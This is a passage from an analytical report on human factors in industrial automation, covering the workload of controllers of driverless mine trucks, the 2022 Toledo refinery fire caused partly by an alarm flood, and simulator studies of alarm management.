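Requiring a person to release a truck after every stop would be impractical, because trucks stop for crewed vehicles all the time. Controllers would soon approve releases without looking, much as the Northparkes operators dismissed their alarms. It makes more sense to require a release only when someone is on foot near a truck or when the area has just had a communications outage.

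A person on the ground should also be able to keep the truck stopped without relying on the control room. The portable stop device that Wilpinjong introduced after its dozer collision would help if the truck then stayed stopped until the same person released it. In *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), the NSW Resources Regulator tells mines to consider stop systems, isolation, mode selection and how people approach a machine to recover it, but lets them choose the method.

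Some stopped trucks can be recovered without anyone approaching on foot. DMIRS asked mines to consider driving them remotely or using a "follow me" function. In December 2019 both trucks were still connected, so remote driving might have been possible if anyone had realised they were. When a truck has actually lost its connection, someone may still have to walk up to it and climb in.

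## The work of controllers who run driverless truck fleets

A controller runs a fleet of driverless trucks, often about 25, over a 12-hour shift, and keeps running the others while one is suspended so that someone can board it. The trucks drive themselves, but controllers now deal with many of the small problems that drivers used to solve in the cab.

### A controller's shift

The controller carries out the day's mining plan with whatever trucks and excavators are working, assigning trucks, reassigning them when an excavator breaks down, and overriding a truck that can't finish its job. At Jimblebar, controllers sometimes had to override a truck by making it tip its load remotely. This was risky because the truck could tip on a red light if the controller didn't check the light first. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues class such a mistake as an input error because the truck only carried out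 a wrong command.

A second person, called the builder, keeps the digital map up to date and takes some radio calls. At mines with crewed trucks, the controller does many of the builder's tasks. The builder's work requires sustained concentration, and operators complained that routine requests for site access kept interrupting it.

Controllers can't rush requests to enter the trucks' area. For the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, a reporter visited Greater Nammuldi, a Rio Tinto iron ore mine. Before her vehicle could enter the area, its occupants logged on to the haulage system and a controller confirmed over the radio that the vehicle was visible. Some information has to come from people in the pit. At the Jimblebar mine, workers closed off a work area by pressing a button in a light vehicle, and driverless trucks drove in when someone forgot to press it.

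For *From truck driver to systems engineer*, Pascoe (2023) interviewed 25 employees at a mine in Western Australia about the work that automation had left for people. This work included clearing objects that the trucks had detected, calling trucks in to load and building the digital map. When a truck stops for an object, someone has to find out whether it is a boulder or a tumbleweed, and a controller who can't see the road may have to ask someone who can.

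Controllers receive requests by radio, by telephone and from people at the desk. Callers can't tell that the controller is already talking to someone else, and may not realise how long the last request will take. According to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, this can lead to frustration and conflict, particularly if the controller has little field experience and rarely meets the callers.

### Why the load can rise when the drivers leave

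Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), compared the causes of incidents with the experiences of people who worked with the trucks. One controller described the work as "relentless." The controller said that a crewed operation had 40 truck drivers who could think for themselves, while one controller looked after an average of 25 driverless trucks and planned all their work, with one builder to help.

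Suppose, for example, that each of 25 drivers makes one small decision every ten minutes, such as steering round a rock or waiting for a grader. That is 150 decisions an hour, and the controller hears about hardly any of them. Even if automation replaces the drivers and handles 90 per cent of these decisions, the controller becomes much busier, because the other 15 an hour go to the control room, one every four minutes.

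Drivers also reported what they noticed. For example, a driver who felt the wheels slip could warn everyone else by radio. In a driverless fleet, the controller has to get this information some other way.

Some of the extra work comes from tasks other than running the trucks. Chirgwin (2021), in *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, found that companies had controllers watch other systems too, including tyre, fuel, weather and creek-level monitoring. Every controller she interviewed had to write manual reports on the shift, although the fleet system already recorded large amounts of data. Controllers mostly thought the reports were meant to save someone else time. Some also ran crewed and driverless trucks together, which place different demands on a controller. A mine could remove much of this work without changing its automation.

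### Inside the control rooms

Peta Chirgwin's is the broadest study of the controller's job. Over six years she observed seven control rooms belonging to four companies in Australian coal and iron ore mining, some running crewed trucks and some driverless ones. She interviewed more than 100 people, mostly one at a time while they worked, and worked as a controller herself for five months.

The control rooms had seemed orderly to her from the outside, but when she worked as a controller, she saw people concentrate intensely for most of a 12-hour shift. It was not uncommon for controllers to go up to six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, and some went the whole shift. Several fell asleep at their desks, although they had sleep pods. Often nobody was free to take over, so controllers who took a break left their work to colleagues or a supervisor and usually came back early.

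Chirgwin also combined the task lists from all seven rooms. Of the 232 tasks needed to run a fleet, the controller did, answered for, advised on or had to know about 122. The controller was directly responsible for 52 tasks, about three times as many as the next role, which had 17. These figures count kinds of task, not how long each takes. Many of the tasks were the same with crewed trucks, but they came more often with driverless trucks. Controllers had something to do every few minutes, and often two things at once.

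Control rooms for driverless trucks had more staff, including builders and technical support, than control rooms for trucks with drivers. Even so, controllers who had worked with both kinds of fleet said that automation had increased their workload, although they had expected it to do the reverse. Most controllers still said they liked the job.

These findings have limitations. Chirgwin was working at the control rooms she observed when she wrote the study, and she measured workload by watching controllers and asking them about it. Being an insider probably helped her to see the missed breaks, which controllers seldom complained about, but it may also have made her more sympathetic to the controllers. Of 50 controllers, 38 reported health problems, from migraines and urinary tract infections to diabetes and tumours. Chirgwin says she has no evidence of a direct link to the work, and without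 a comparison group nobody can tell how many other shift workers would report the same. The evidence of missed breaks is much firmer because they are easy to observe, and they harm attention whatever their effect on health.

In a later case study, *The Future of Skills in Mining Automation Control Rooms*, Chirgwin (2022) observed and interviewed ten controllers in a room that ran 100 driverless trucks. The ten may have worked on different shifts, so each may have handled more than ten trucks at a time. At 25 trucks per person, four controllers could have covered the fleet. From this and her other observations and interviews, Chirgwin identified the main human factors problems as situation awareness, multitasking, working memory, vigilance, workload, trust in the system and the amount of information to process. She did not measure any of these, but the list is a useful guide to what later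 studies could measure.

### Busy and isolated

Lund's *What happens to work when mining technology becomes autonomous?* describes a qualitative study that followed an open-pit mine in northern Sweden as it introduced driverless trucks. His doctoral thesis, which Luleå University of Technology presented in *Humans remain crucial in industrial automation* (February 2026), combines a case study of driverless haulage with a review of earlier research and interviews with people who design the technology. Lund found that operators take on more responsibility for the whole system, while their work risks becoming more rule-bound and less social.

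*Autonomy for whom?*, an article from the same university on driverless haulage at an open-pit mine, reports that operators' tasks became more varied but also more standardised and bureaucratic, and that operators had less social contact. One explanation for the increase in both variety and rules is that human drivers can settle who goes first over the radio, but driverless trucks can't, so the mine needs a procedure and someone in the control room to apply it.

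Controllers can be isolated despite constant radio calls. A call asking for access involves little conversation, and the controllers Chirgwin studied rarely had time for personal talk even with the people next to them. This matters in practice because a water cart driver who knows the controller is more likely to mention, without being asked, that a ramp looks slippery.

### Twenty-five trucks per person

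The figure of 25 trucks per controller comes from one interview, but the BBC gives the same ratio for Rio Tinto's operations centre in Perth, which was then running more than 360 driverless trucks. The mining contractor Thiess reports a lower ratio, with roughly two or three controllers able to manage up to 20 machines, or about seven to ten each. Its fleet also includes drills and dozers, which probably need more attention than trucks, as the Wilpinjong dozers did.

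The basic fan-out formula shows what 25 trucks require:

25 = NT/IT + 1, so NT/IT = 24

Each truck must run unattended between problems for 24 times as long as the controller takes to deal with one. If a problem takes one minute on average, that is 24 minutes. Even then, the controller would deal with one problem a minute without a pause, or 720 over the shift.

Under the 70 per cent limit on busy time that Cummings and Mitchell cited, each truck has to run for almost 35 minutes between problems, instead of 24. This assumes that the controller does no other work. If access requests, reports and telephone calls take up 20 minutes of every hour (another made-up figure), only 22 of the 42 minutes allowed by the limit are left for trucks. Each truck then has to run for more than an hour between problems, so a controller can have too many trucks even when they are very reliable.

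The average also doesn't show how busy the worst periods are. Trucks share a network, roads and weather, so their problems cluster. Suppose a network fault stops ten trucks at once and a controller restarts them one at a time, taking a minute for each. The last truck waits nine minutes, and the ten together wait 45 minutes. If the same ten stops were spread evenly over an hour, no truck would wait for another. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote an account by Pascoe and his co-authors of supervisors facing network outages, truck slides and broken-down machines while already monitoring. People in the pit probably also call more at such times to ask why the trucks have stopped.

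A mine that staffs for its average workload will have too few controllers during busy hours. An extra controller on each shift would help with both problems Chirgwin described, by covering breaks in quiet periods and taking over some of the trucks in busy ones.

### Wet roads and the Jimblebar collision

At about 11 pm on 16 March 2019, an empty driverless truck at Jimblebar lost traction on a wet haul road and slid into the path of a loaded one. At impact, the empty truck was travelling at about 14 kilometres per hour and the loaded one at 27. Nobody was hurt, and nobody was thought to be working nearby. *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* reports that both trucks lost traction, but the regulator's account mentions only the empty one doing so.

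BHP attributed the collision to a fast-moving weather system. Andrew Chaplyn, the director of mines safety at DMIRS, said in ATN's *Incidents at BHP and Fortescue mines attract Department of Mines* that BHP had confirmed it had not applied its speed restriction procedures to the trucks because the weather arrived so suddenly. DMIRS asked what interim controls the mine had introduced and issued an Improvement Notice requiring adequate controls until the department finished its investigation. In the same statement, DMIRS stressed the need to verify local conditions, which fits this collision better than the one at Christmas Creek.

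Rain caused the slide, but BHP's explanation also suggests a weakness in the procedure. The trucks couldn't detect a wet road, so someone had to notice the rain, realise that it had made the road slippery and slow the trucks. In a storm, the road can easily become slippery before anyone has done all this, especially at night. It is unclear from either account what the controller knew about the rain or when, so there's no basis for calling the controller inattentive.

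The Western Australian incident summaries include ten cases of driverless trucks losing traction on wet roads. In July 2017, an empty truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 kilometres per hour when its rear wheels slipped. It braked to 9 kilometres per hour, left its programmed path, braked harder and slid into a windrow. The sequence took nine seconds. The initial investigation indicated that someone had put too much water on the ramp, and engineers concluded from the truck's data that it had operated as designed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues question whether emergency braking was the best response to a slide.

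In other cases, a truck slid about 20 metres on a freshly watered road near an excavator, and another turned about 90 degrees on a ramp and rolled onto its side. After rain in February 2020, a driverless truck ran into the back of another on a ramp.

A controller with 25 trucks can do almost nothing in nine seconds. The controller needs to act earlier, while there is still time to set a speed limit or close the ramp, and depends on other people for information. The water cart driver knows where the cart has just sprayed, a grader driver can feel the surface, and a supervisor can see rain coming. The controller can't observe any of this directly but can slow every truck on the ramp. This is distributed situation awareness, and it fails if the water cart driver doesn't think to call or the controller is busy with another call.

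The overwatered ramp and the storm need different remedies. Someone had watered the ramp, so the controller only had to be told. Rio Tinto was testing a driverless water cart at Greater Nammuldi when the BBC visited, and such a cart could in principle send its spraying record to the haulage system, which could then lower the speed limit where the cart had sprayed. In a sudden storm, perhaps nobody knows the road is wet until the first truck slips. The system could then immediately slow all the trucks in the area. It would sometimes slow them unnecessarily, but the lost production would cost much less than a collision. Robin Burgess-Limerick told the BBC that the trucks themselves need to get better at detecting moisture.

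Better detection would remove a large problem for controllers. At Jimblebar, Pascoe and colleagues found that the most common hazard for driverless trucks was road conditions, including objects on the road, while for crewed trucks it was the driver's awareness.

### Control rooms in cities

Mines usually put their first control rooms for driverless trucks on site, but companies have increasingly moved controllers to remote centres. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think this makes it harder for controllers to maintain accurate situation awareness. That seems likely, although on-site controllers have limited direct contact with the pit too. Chirgwin describes some on-site rooms as soundproof and separated from the mine by a barrier. Controllers there can't feel the ramps as a driver would, but they know when it has been raining and may share meals with field staff such as the water cart driver.

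Chirgwin saw one company's control room before and after it moved to a city, and found little benefit to the controllers. They had lived in a camp a few minutes from work and now travelled more than half an hour each way. Most had to drive home after a 12-hour shift because public transport didn't fit their hours. Most crews still seemed short of people, although the move was presumably meant to make it easier to find staff.

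Chirgwin's comparison is a bit unfair to the city. A controller at a remote mine has a short trip to work but spends days at a time away from home. Jess Cowie, who used to operate drills by hand and now directs automated ones from Perth, told the BBC that she was glad to be rid of the dust, the noise and the time away from her family. Chirgwin also noted that breaks seemed to improve at one city control centre. In the six years between her visits, the company had also expanded its driverless fleet and combined it with the crewed one, so the move to the city wasn't the only reason for a heavier workload.

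Controllers also seemed to have lost some of their authority to make decisions after the move, a less visible change that may matter more for safety. Chirgwin (2026), in *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, argues that an operator can understand a situation accurately and still not know whether they are allowed to act on it. In her example, operators at a remote centre are responsible for more than 20 trucks each and are unsure whether to step in or wait for the system to correct itself. She constructed the example to illustrate her argument, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But a controller in Perth who hears about rain 1,500 kilometres away will take longer to slow the trucks if they have to ask someone first.

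On present evidence, working from a control centre in a city is probably better for many controllers' family lives, but it probably also means they know less about the pit. A company that bases its controllers in a city can partly compensate by having someone in the pit report road conditions every shift and by letting controllers slow the fleet without asking permission.

### Finding and training controllers

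Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which mines expand their driverless fleets faster than they can find controllers, the shortage overloads the controllers they have, and some burn out and leave, worsening the shortage. Chirgwin saw companies refuse to release controllers for training because it would reduce production, and experienced controllers from crewed operations often waited two or three months for training on the new system. When the training came, the manufacturer mostly taught them how to use its own product. They learned the rest from colleagues, who had also learned it from colleagues.

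Australia's first nationally recognised training for mine controllers, which Chirgwin helped to write, began in 2020. Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology* describes a Certificate IV in autonomous control and remote operations that Rio Tinto developed with the state government and a technical college, South Metro TAFE. Such courses can teach planning and communication, but Chirgwin found it difficult to reproduce the pressures of a real control room at a college without the latest technology.

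Evans (2026), in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*, cites a projection by AUSMASA, an Australian skills body, that the number of truck drivers will fall by more than 10 per cent by 2028. BHP has invested around A$300 million in two training centres that also take people with no mining experience. At Newmont's Boddington gold mine, many former truck drivers and drill operators now supervise machines from a control room, though some left rather than retrain. Enrolment in mining engineering courses has dropped by more than 60 per cent in ten years, but this is weak evidence about the supply of controllers, since Chirgwin found that engineers weren't necessarily the best people for the job. None of these figures is a direct count of controllers.

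Lakshmi Anitha, who leads automation training at the equipment maker Epiroc, told Evans that the biggest gap is usually in mindset and decision-making, rarely in technical ability. Epiroc's courses include classroom teaching, simulation and practice on the job. Luleå University of Technology in Sweden quotes Lund as saying that companies should involve operators much earlier when they develop new systems. Chirgwin's controllers likewise complained that engineers chose technology without asking the people who would have to run it.

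Former truck drivers know how a truck behaves on a greasy ramp, which is hard to teach in a control room. They will become scarcer as mines switch to driverless trucks. Roy Hill, another iron ore mine in Western Australia, finished converting all 78 of its trucks in late 2025. Sharon Parker, who studies technology and work, compared the problem with that of airline pilots, who have to do a certain amount of flying by hand to keep up their skills. Controllers could rotate through shifts in the pit, as the longwall miners do underground, although those based in Perth would need a two-hour flight to get there.

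## Alarm overload at the BP-Husky Toledo refinery, 2022

On the evening of 20 September 2022, a fire at a BP-run oil refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey. They had been draining a flammable liquid from a drum that normally held gas. In the 12 hours before the fire, the control room console for that part of the refinery received more than 3,700 alarms. The main account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

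### What a board operator does

A board operator runs several refinery units from screens in a control room. Automatic controllers make most of the moment-to-moment adjustments. If the level in a drum rises, for example, a controller opens the outlet valve until the level returns to its target. The board operator sets the targets, watches for trends and can switch a valve to manual. Outside operators work among the equipment, reading gauges, opening hand valves and draining vessels, and talk to the control room by radio.

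An alarm is meant to alert the board operator to a problem that automatic control can't correct and that a person needs to act on. Its colour or tone shows how urgent it is. Alarms allow one person to look after hundreds of measurements without watching each of them, but only if the alarms come slowly enough. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them.

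At Toledo, one board operator normally looked after five process units and a flare. Two operators were on duty on the night of the fire. One had qualified recently and had worked the console alone for less than a month. The other had six years' experience and had come in to help after a phone call.

Toledo's operators rotated through several jobs. After the fire, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, warned BP that this rotation could leave operators with less expertise in any one unit when something went wrong. In longwall mining, however, rotation keeps miners in touch with work underground.

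### How naphtha reached the fuel gas drum

The refinery's crude tower separated crude oil into products. Naphtha, a light and flammable liquid, left the top as vapour, condensed and collected in an overhead drum. From there it normally went to the hydrotreater for further processing and to the coker gas plant, where an absorber tower used it to remove sulphur compounds from gas. The cleaned gas then flowed to the fuel gas drum, which supplied the refinery's furnaces and boilers.

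The trouble began the evening before the fire, when a board operator partly closed the valve that lets water out of the overhead drum because another unit needed more water. The water level rose, its alarm sounded at 10.40 pm, and the board operator acknowledged it. The refinery had recently replaced the level gauge, and nobody had told the operators that water would now spill into the naphtha at a reading of 69 per cent instead of 100 per cent. By 11.45 pm, water was flowing out with the naphtha.

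The console averaged fewer than ten alarms an hour on 19 September, and there was no alarm flood at this point. The board operator saw the level reading but didn't know what it now meant, so a quieter console would not have helped.

The water upset the absorber tower, and automatic level controls sent the extra liquid to the hydrotreater's heat exchangers, where the pressure rose. By about 7.13 am a relief valve was opening and closing so violently that the pipes shook. Outside operators asked at 7.48 am to bypass that section. The refinery coordinator, who was in charge of the control room, agreed at 7.55 am, but a leak had started a minute earlier and kept them from reaching the bypass valve. At 8.12 am a drain pipe broke off and naphtha poured out but did not catch fire. The refinery shut down the hydrotreater.

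The coker gas plant could no longer send its naphtha to the hydrotreater, so operators closed its naphtha supply and opened a bypass line that carried gas around the plant. They described the plant as "in bypass", but the gas inlet to the absorber tower was still open. This left the tower connected to the fuel gas drum through the bypass line.

The crude tower kept running, and its naphtha could go only to a storage tank. The tower's pressure rose above the relief valve setting 11 times during the day shift.

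The night shift arrived at about 4.30 pm. Shortly before 5 pm, a board operator cut off the light crude oil feeding the tower to reduce the amount of naphtha. Another pump automatically sped up to keep the total flow constant, so heavy crude abruptly replaced the light. At about 5.30 pm the tower began to overheat, and a surge of vapour condensed into the overhead drum. The drum went from 65 to 89 per cent full in less than two minutes. If the drum overflowed, liquid could reach a compressor and shut down another unit.

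At 5.41 pm the board operators opened the naphtha valve to the coker gas plant. They thought a drum beyond the plant, which was only 36 per cent full, could hold the excess. They didn't know that the day shift had closed the valve at the bottom of the absorber tower, so naphtha could not get through. The tower filled up to its gas inlet, and at about 6.09 pm naphtha began to run through the bypass line into the fuel gas drum. The Board thinks this would probably have happened even with the bottom valve open, but more slowly.

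### The two men at the drum

When a board operator noticed the fuel gas drum's alarm, outside operators went to look. They found liquid above the top of the sight glass, the window that shows the level, and started draining it into the flare system and a sewer. A board operator told them to "just drain it as fast as you guys can". But the drain to the flare system could carry only about 9,800 barrels a day, and more than 18,700 were flowing into the coker gas plant. The outside operators could not stop the flow at its source, but a board operator could have done so by closing the naphtha valve, which stayed open until 7.04 pm.

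Any liquid in this drum was usually water mixed with amine, a chemical that removes hydrogen sulphide from gas. The mixture doesn't burn but can give off toxic hydrogen sulphide, so the shift supervisor told the men to keep breathing apparatus nearby. The brothers wore theirs, but it offered no protection against a fire. If their masks were on, the apparatus would also have kept them from smelling the naphtha, which another worker noticed just before the fire.

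The Board concluded that the brothers "may have believed" they were draining amine and water. The evidence is indirect but fairly good, because the supervisor and others believed the same thing, and the people outside didn't know that the board operators had sent naphtha to the coker gas plant.

An operator who compared the drum's two level gauges and knew how they worked could have inferred that the liquid inside was naphtha. One gauge used radar, which works with any liquid. The other calculated the level from the liquid's weight, on the assumption that it was amine and water. Because naphtha is lighter, the weight-based gauge stuck at about 67 per cent while the radar gauge reached the top of its range.

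At about 6.32 pm the brothers opened a small valve at the second gauge to let out more liquid. This made the gauge's reading drop to zero although the drum was still full, and a board operator said over the radio that the level "might have broke".

The brothers then took the cover off a maintenance valve and released naphtha through it onto the ground. The refinery's general draining procedure prohibited this, but there was no procedure for liquid in the fuel gas drum. A gas detector's alarm had been sounding outside since 6.30 pm, but a configuration error had disabled that alarm in the control room, where only the detector's reading was available. The vapour caught fire at 6.46 pm, probably from a nearby furnace.

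The concept of distributed situation awareness fits these last minutes well. The board operators knew where they had sent the naphtha, and the men outside knew that the drum was full and how they were draining it, but nobody combined this information in time.

### How bad the flood was

The Board counted 3,712 alarms between 6.50 am and 6.49 pm, three minutes after the fire started.

3,712 alarms ÷ 720 minutes ≈ 5.2 a minute ≈ 52 every ten minutes

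An alarm flood usually means more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator, which allows about a minute for each alarm. The day shift seems to have had the usual single board operator, who would have faced about five times that rate. If two people shared 52 alarms equally, each would still have 26. Two operators also can't divide the work cleanly, because a change one makes may set off an alarm the other has to explain.

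The average also does not show how bad the worst periods were. The table compares the console's figures with published guidance, including guidance from the ASM Consortium, a group of companies and universities that studies abnormal situations in process plants.

| Alarms in ten minutes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| More than 10 | Alarm flood |
| 20 to 100 after an upset | "Hard to cope with", according to EEMUA 191 |
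| More than 50 | The ASM Consortium calls for an assessment of the alarms' impact |
| 52 | Toledo's average over the 12 hours |
| More than 100 after an upset | "Definitely excessive", according to EEMUA 191 |
| 281 | The night shift's peak before the fire |

At the peak, an alarm sounded about every two seconds. Even half that rate would have been well into EEMUA's top category, in which operators are very likely to stop using the alarm system. The rate was above 50 alarms per ten minutes for a total of four hours that day.

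These counts overstate the number of separate problems, because many alarms were repeats. Between 5.30 and 6.45 pm the console received 765 alarms from 203 different sources, and six of those sources produced nearly half of the alarms. If each source had sounded only once, the console would have received 27 alarms every ten minutes, or 13 or 14 for each operator, which is far more manageable but still a flood.

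The Board concluded that board operators could have prevented or stopped the flow of naphtha to the drum with better use of techniques for reducing repeat alarms. That is possible but optimistic, because even removing every repeat would have left the operators above the threshold.

### What the flood delayed or hid

The alarm that sounded most often was also one of the most useful. It reported a high flow from the coker gas plant, the source of the naphtha, to the fuel gas drum. At 6.30 pm it went off 22 times in one minute. The Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. An alarm that repeats every few seconds is easy to mistake for a faulty sensor, especially among so many others.

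At 6.06 pm a board operator shelved, or temporarily hid from the alarm list, the absorber tower's two high-level alarms, which had been active for 13 minutes. The tower overflowed three minutes later. Shelving is a legitimate way to reduce clutter, and the operators had deliberately sent liquid to the tower, so they may have expected a high level. The Northparkes operators also dismissed alarms, but out of habit.

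The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6.10 pm, and a board operator radioed the outside operators six or seven minutes later. The console received 55 alarms in that time. One board operator later described "feeling very overwhelmed", with alarms "still just pouring in", so the alarm flood very probably contributed to the delay. But an earlier call would mainly have brought people to the drum sooner to drain it. The more serious problem was that the board operators responded to the full drum without finding out what was filling it.

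A better display might have helped the operators. After an overfilled tower at BP's Texas City refinery led to an explosion that killed 15 people in 2005, the Board recommended a display that compared the liquid entering a unit with the liquid leaving it. Toledo's console had no such display for the absorber tower. It would have shown on one screen, without another alarm, that naphtha was flowing in and none was leaving at the bottom.

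### What mattered more than the alarms

The lack of an interlock on the absorber tower probably mattered most. An interlock would have automatically closed the naphtha valve when the level in the tower got too high. The designers of the coker gas plant had included one but deleted it in 2016. According to a project note, the interlock was good design, but a relief valve was enough. The relief valve protected the tower from bursting, but it could not keep liquid out of the bypass line.

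The tower's high-level alarms sounded 16 minutes before it overflowed. An interlock set at the same level would have closed the valve at that point, regardless of what the operators had noticed. The overhead drum would still have been too full, and the refinery might have lost the compressor and the unit that depended on it. That would have been expensive, but naphtha would not have reached the fuel gas drum by this route.

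BP instead counted alarms and the operators' response to them as one of the safeguards. The Board found that BP's own guidance allowed this only if operators had enough time to respond. Once naphtha reached the fuel gas drum, it took about seven minutes to fill the part that the gauges could measure. That is very little time to notice an alarm, trace the liquid through two units and close the right valve, even when little else is happening.

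The refinery had also had a warning in November 2019, when it lost steam and the overhead drum began to overfill. A board operator opened the same naphtha valve, the absorber tower filled, and naphtha ran through the same bypass line into the fuel gas drum. The level gauges also disagreed in the same way. That time, operators closed the valve before naphtha reached the furnaces. The Board does not say how many alarms they were dealing with.

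BP's investigators recommended only measures against a blockage that cold weather had caused in another part of the coker gas plant. The team that reviewed the plant's hazards in 2020 didn't consider the 2019 overflow into the fuel gas drum, because the drum belonged to a different unit's review.

Managers could also have stopped the crude tower that afternoon. Between about 3 and 4 pm, managers and process engineers discussed shutting it down or putting it into circulation, which means cutting off new crude and recirculating the oil already inside. The tower's pressure had exceeded the relief setting eight times by then, but they decided to do neither. One of them summarised the meeting in an email but never sent it, and the Board found no evidence that anyone told the night shift's coordinator or board operators the outcome. The coordinator said he had "never seen it operate like that"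 and had no technical guidance for it.

The alarm flood doesn't explain this decision, since the people at the meeting were not running the console. The tower also looked calmer by the time the night shift arrived. Between 4.20 and 4.30 pm, during the shift change, the console received only three alarms, which may have made the situation seem safer than it was. A board operator later told investigators he had thought of the evening's trouble as a "normal upset".

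After the fire, the refinery's new owner wrote a procedure that, under the same conditions, would have required operators to shut the tower down or put it into circulation before noon. Such a rule is easier to write in hindsight, but relief valves are for emergencies, and one that keeps opening is a clear sign that a process is not under control. Refinery staff already had the authority to stop unsafe work, but each of them had to judge whether conditions were bad enough, whereas a written limit sets that threshold in advance.

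Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Shutting down a crude tower is complicated and expensive, which may be one reason the managers hesitated. Closing a single valve when the level in a vessel is high is much simpler and cheaper.

The Board gives only the last step, the release of naphtha to the ground, as the formal cause. It lists the missing safeguards, the decision to keep running, the alarms and the 2019 overflow as contributing factors. This ranking puts too much weight on two men who were following an instruction to drain the drum quickly and probably didn't know what was in it.

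### Alarm standards

Alarm floods were a known danger long before Toledo. In July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, almost the same rate as Toledo's peak. As at Toledo, liquid had overfilled a vessel after hours of disturbance. The case shaped the British guide EEMUA 191, which the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999.

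The American standard, ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2, covers the whole life of an alarm, starting with whether the plant needs it. An alarm that only prompts the operator to pass on a message, for instance, could go to someone else.

ISA-18.2 also describes ways to reduce repeated and irrelevant alarms. With a deadband, an alarm that sounds at a level of 80 per cent might not clear until the level falls to 75, so small ripples around 80 don't set it off repeatedly. A delay also reduces repeats by ignoring brief changes. State-based alarming switches off alarms that are meaningless in the current state, such as a low-flow alarm in a unit that has been shut down. Toledo already used some state-based alarming, as well as priorities and shelving. Researchers have tested alarm redesigns on simulated plants, which shows more directly whether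 the redesigns help operators find a fault.

The main weakness the Board found in ISA-18.2 is its target for alarm floods. Under this target, an alarm system should be in flood for less than about 1 per cent of the time, measured over at least 30 days. One per cent of 30 days is 7.2 hours, so a plant could meet the target even if one operator spent seven hours of a single shift in a severe flood.

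Toledo's figures show how a monthly average can hide a day of alarm overload. If the other 29 days of September 2022 had been as quiet as January, the month would have averaged about 13 alarms an hour and been in flood about 2.5 per cent of the time. That would have missed ISA's target, but both figures would have been lower than those for August, when the refinery was restarting equipment. BP's scheme rated August as "improving", the middle of its three grades. BP's secondary measure, based on the number of alarms in any ten minutes, would have clearly identified 20 September.

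### What has changed since

The Ohio Refining Company, which took over the refinery in February 2023, made several physical changes. The fuel gas drum now drains automatically into the flare system, and a barrier prevents draining to the sewer in normal operation. A new console alarm sounds if the drum's two level gauges disagree by more than 10 per cent, which warns operators that the liquid is probably flammable. On the night of the fire, nobody had worked out that a disagreement between the gauges meant this.

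The company also limited how far the naphtha valve to the coker gas plant can open, which keeps the flow to about 10,000 barrels a day, close to what the drain to the flare system can carry. The limit gives operators more time, but the valve doesn't close when the absorber tower is full. If the tower's bottom valve were shut, as it was in 2022, naphtha would still overflow eventually.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the company to build in automatic protection against overfilling, so that safety would not depend on people alone. Its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* lists the request as open, with an acceptable response.

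The U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed its alarm recommendation in December 2024. According to the Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* on alarms, the company adopted EEMUA's guidance for the period after an upset and now measures alarm floods daily as well as monthly. Its engineers review each case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The company also carried out alarm rationalization, a review meant to keep only the alarms that need a response and rank them by priority. The Board accepted that this had significantly improved the crude tower's console, but the summary gives no alarm rates from before or after.

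Another recommendation called for clearer rules on when to stop a process that is becoming too hard to manage. The Board found that the company had done everything it asked except treat an unplanned change of crude oil as an abnormal situation (quoted in Coyle, 2024, *CSB Updates Status of Seven Accident Investigation Recommendation*). Such a change had set off the last upset before the fire. The Board closed the recommendation in May 2025 as an "acceptable alternative action" (Messer, 2025, *Board Action Report*).

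The Board also asked ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods, including their length and peak rate. In May 2025 the Board rated ISA's response acceptable but kept the request open (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *Board Action Report*, 2025). ISA has announced that its committee is starting work on a third edition of the standard.

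## Experiments on alarms, automation and AI advice in simulated process plants

Researchers with a simulator can repeat the same plant upset and change only the alarms, the automation or the advice. They can't do this with a real incident such as the one at Toledo, so nobody can say how the operators there would have done with fewer alarms. Researchers have run such experiments on a simulated ethylene plant, formaldehyde plant and distillation column.

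### The ethylene plant and the stuck valve

In *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022), Simonson, Keebler and colleagues tested eleven qualified console operators on a realistic ethylene plant simulator. They combined three levels of alarm management (none, rationalization and state-based alarms) with the presence or absence of automation. Each operator worked under every condition, so differences in skill between operators affected the comparisons less.

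Some of the same researchers described the task in Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021). A refrigeration compressor tripped, and the operator had to isolate the plant by closing valves and stopping pumps while excess gas burned off in a flare. In each scenario, a different valve stayed open although the display showed it as closed, and the operator had to discover this while still isolating the plant.

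With no alarm management, the upset set off about 250 alarms, which would be a flood even if spread over the longest session, 45 minutes. State-based alarms reduced this to about five. The automation, called safe park, carried out most of the routine steps and cut the operator's moves from about 120 to about eight.

The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which operators rated mental and physical demands, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they thought they had done. They also used the simulator to record how much gas went to the flare between the first alarm and when the operator identified the fault.

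Both state-based alarms and safe park lowered workload ratings. Safe park also reduced flaring, but state-based alarms left it about the same. Chemical Processing reports reductions of 35 to 70 per cent in response time, workload and flaring for the two techniques together.

Simonson and colleagues sound more positive about alarm management in the journal paper, where they report that both it and automation significantly affected workload and performance. However, their test, a MANOVA, examines several outcomes jointly, so a strong effect on workload could produce a significant result for alarm management even if flaring hardly changed. The magazine article may also cover only part of the experiment, since it describes two levels of alarm management and four scenarios, while the journal paper describes three and six.

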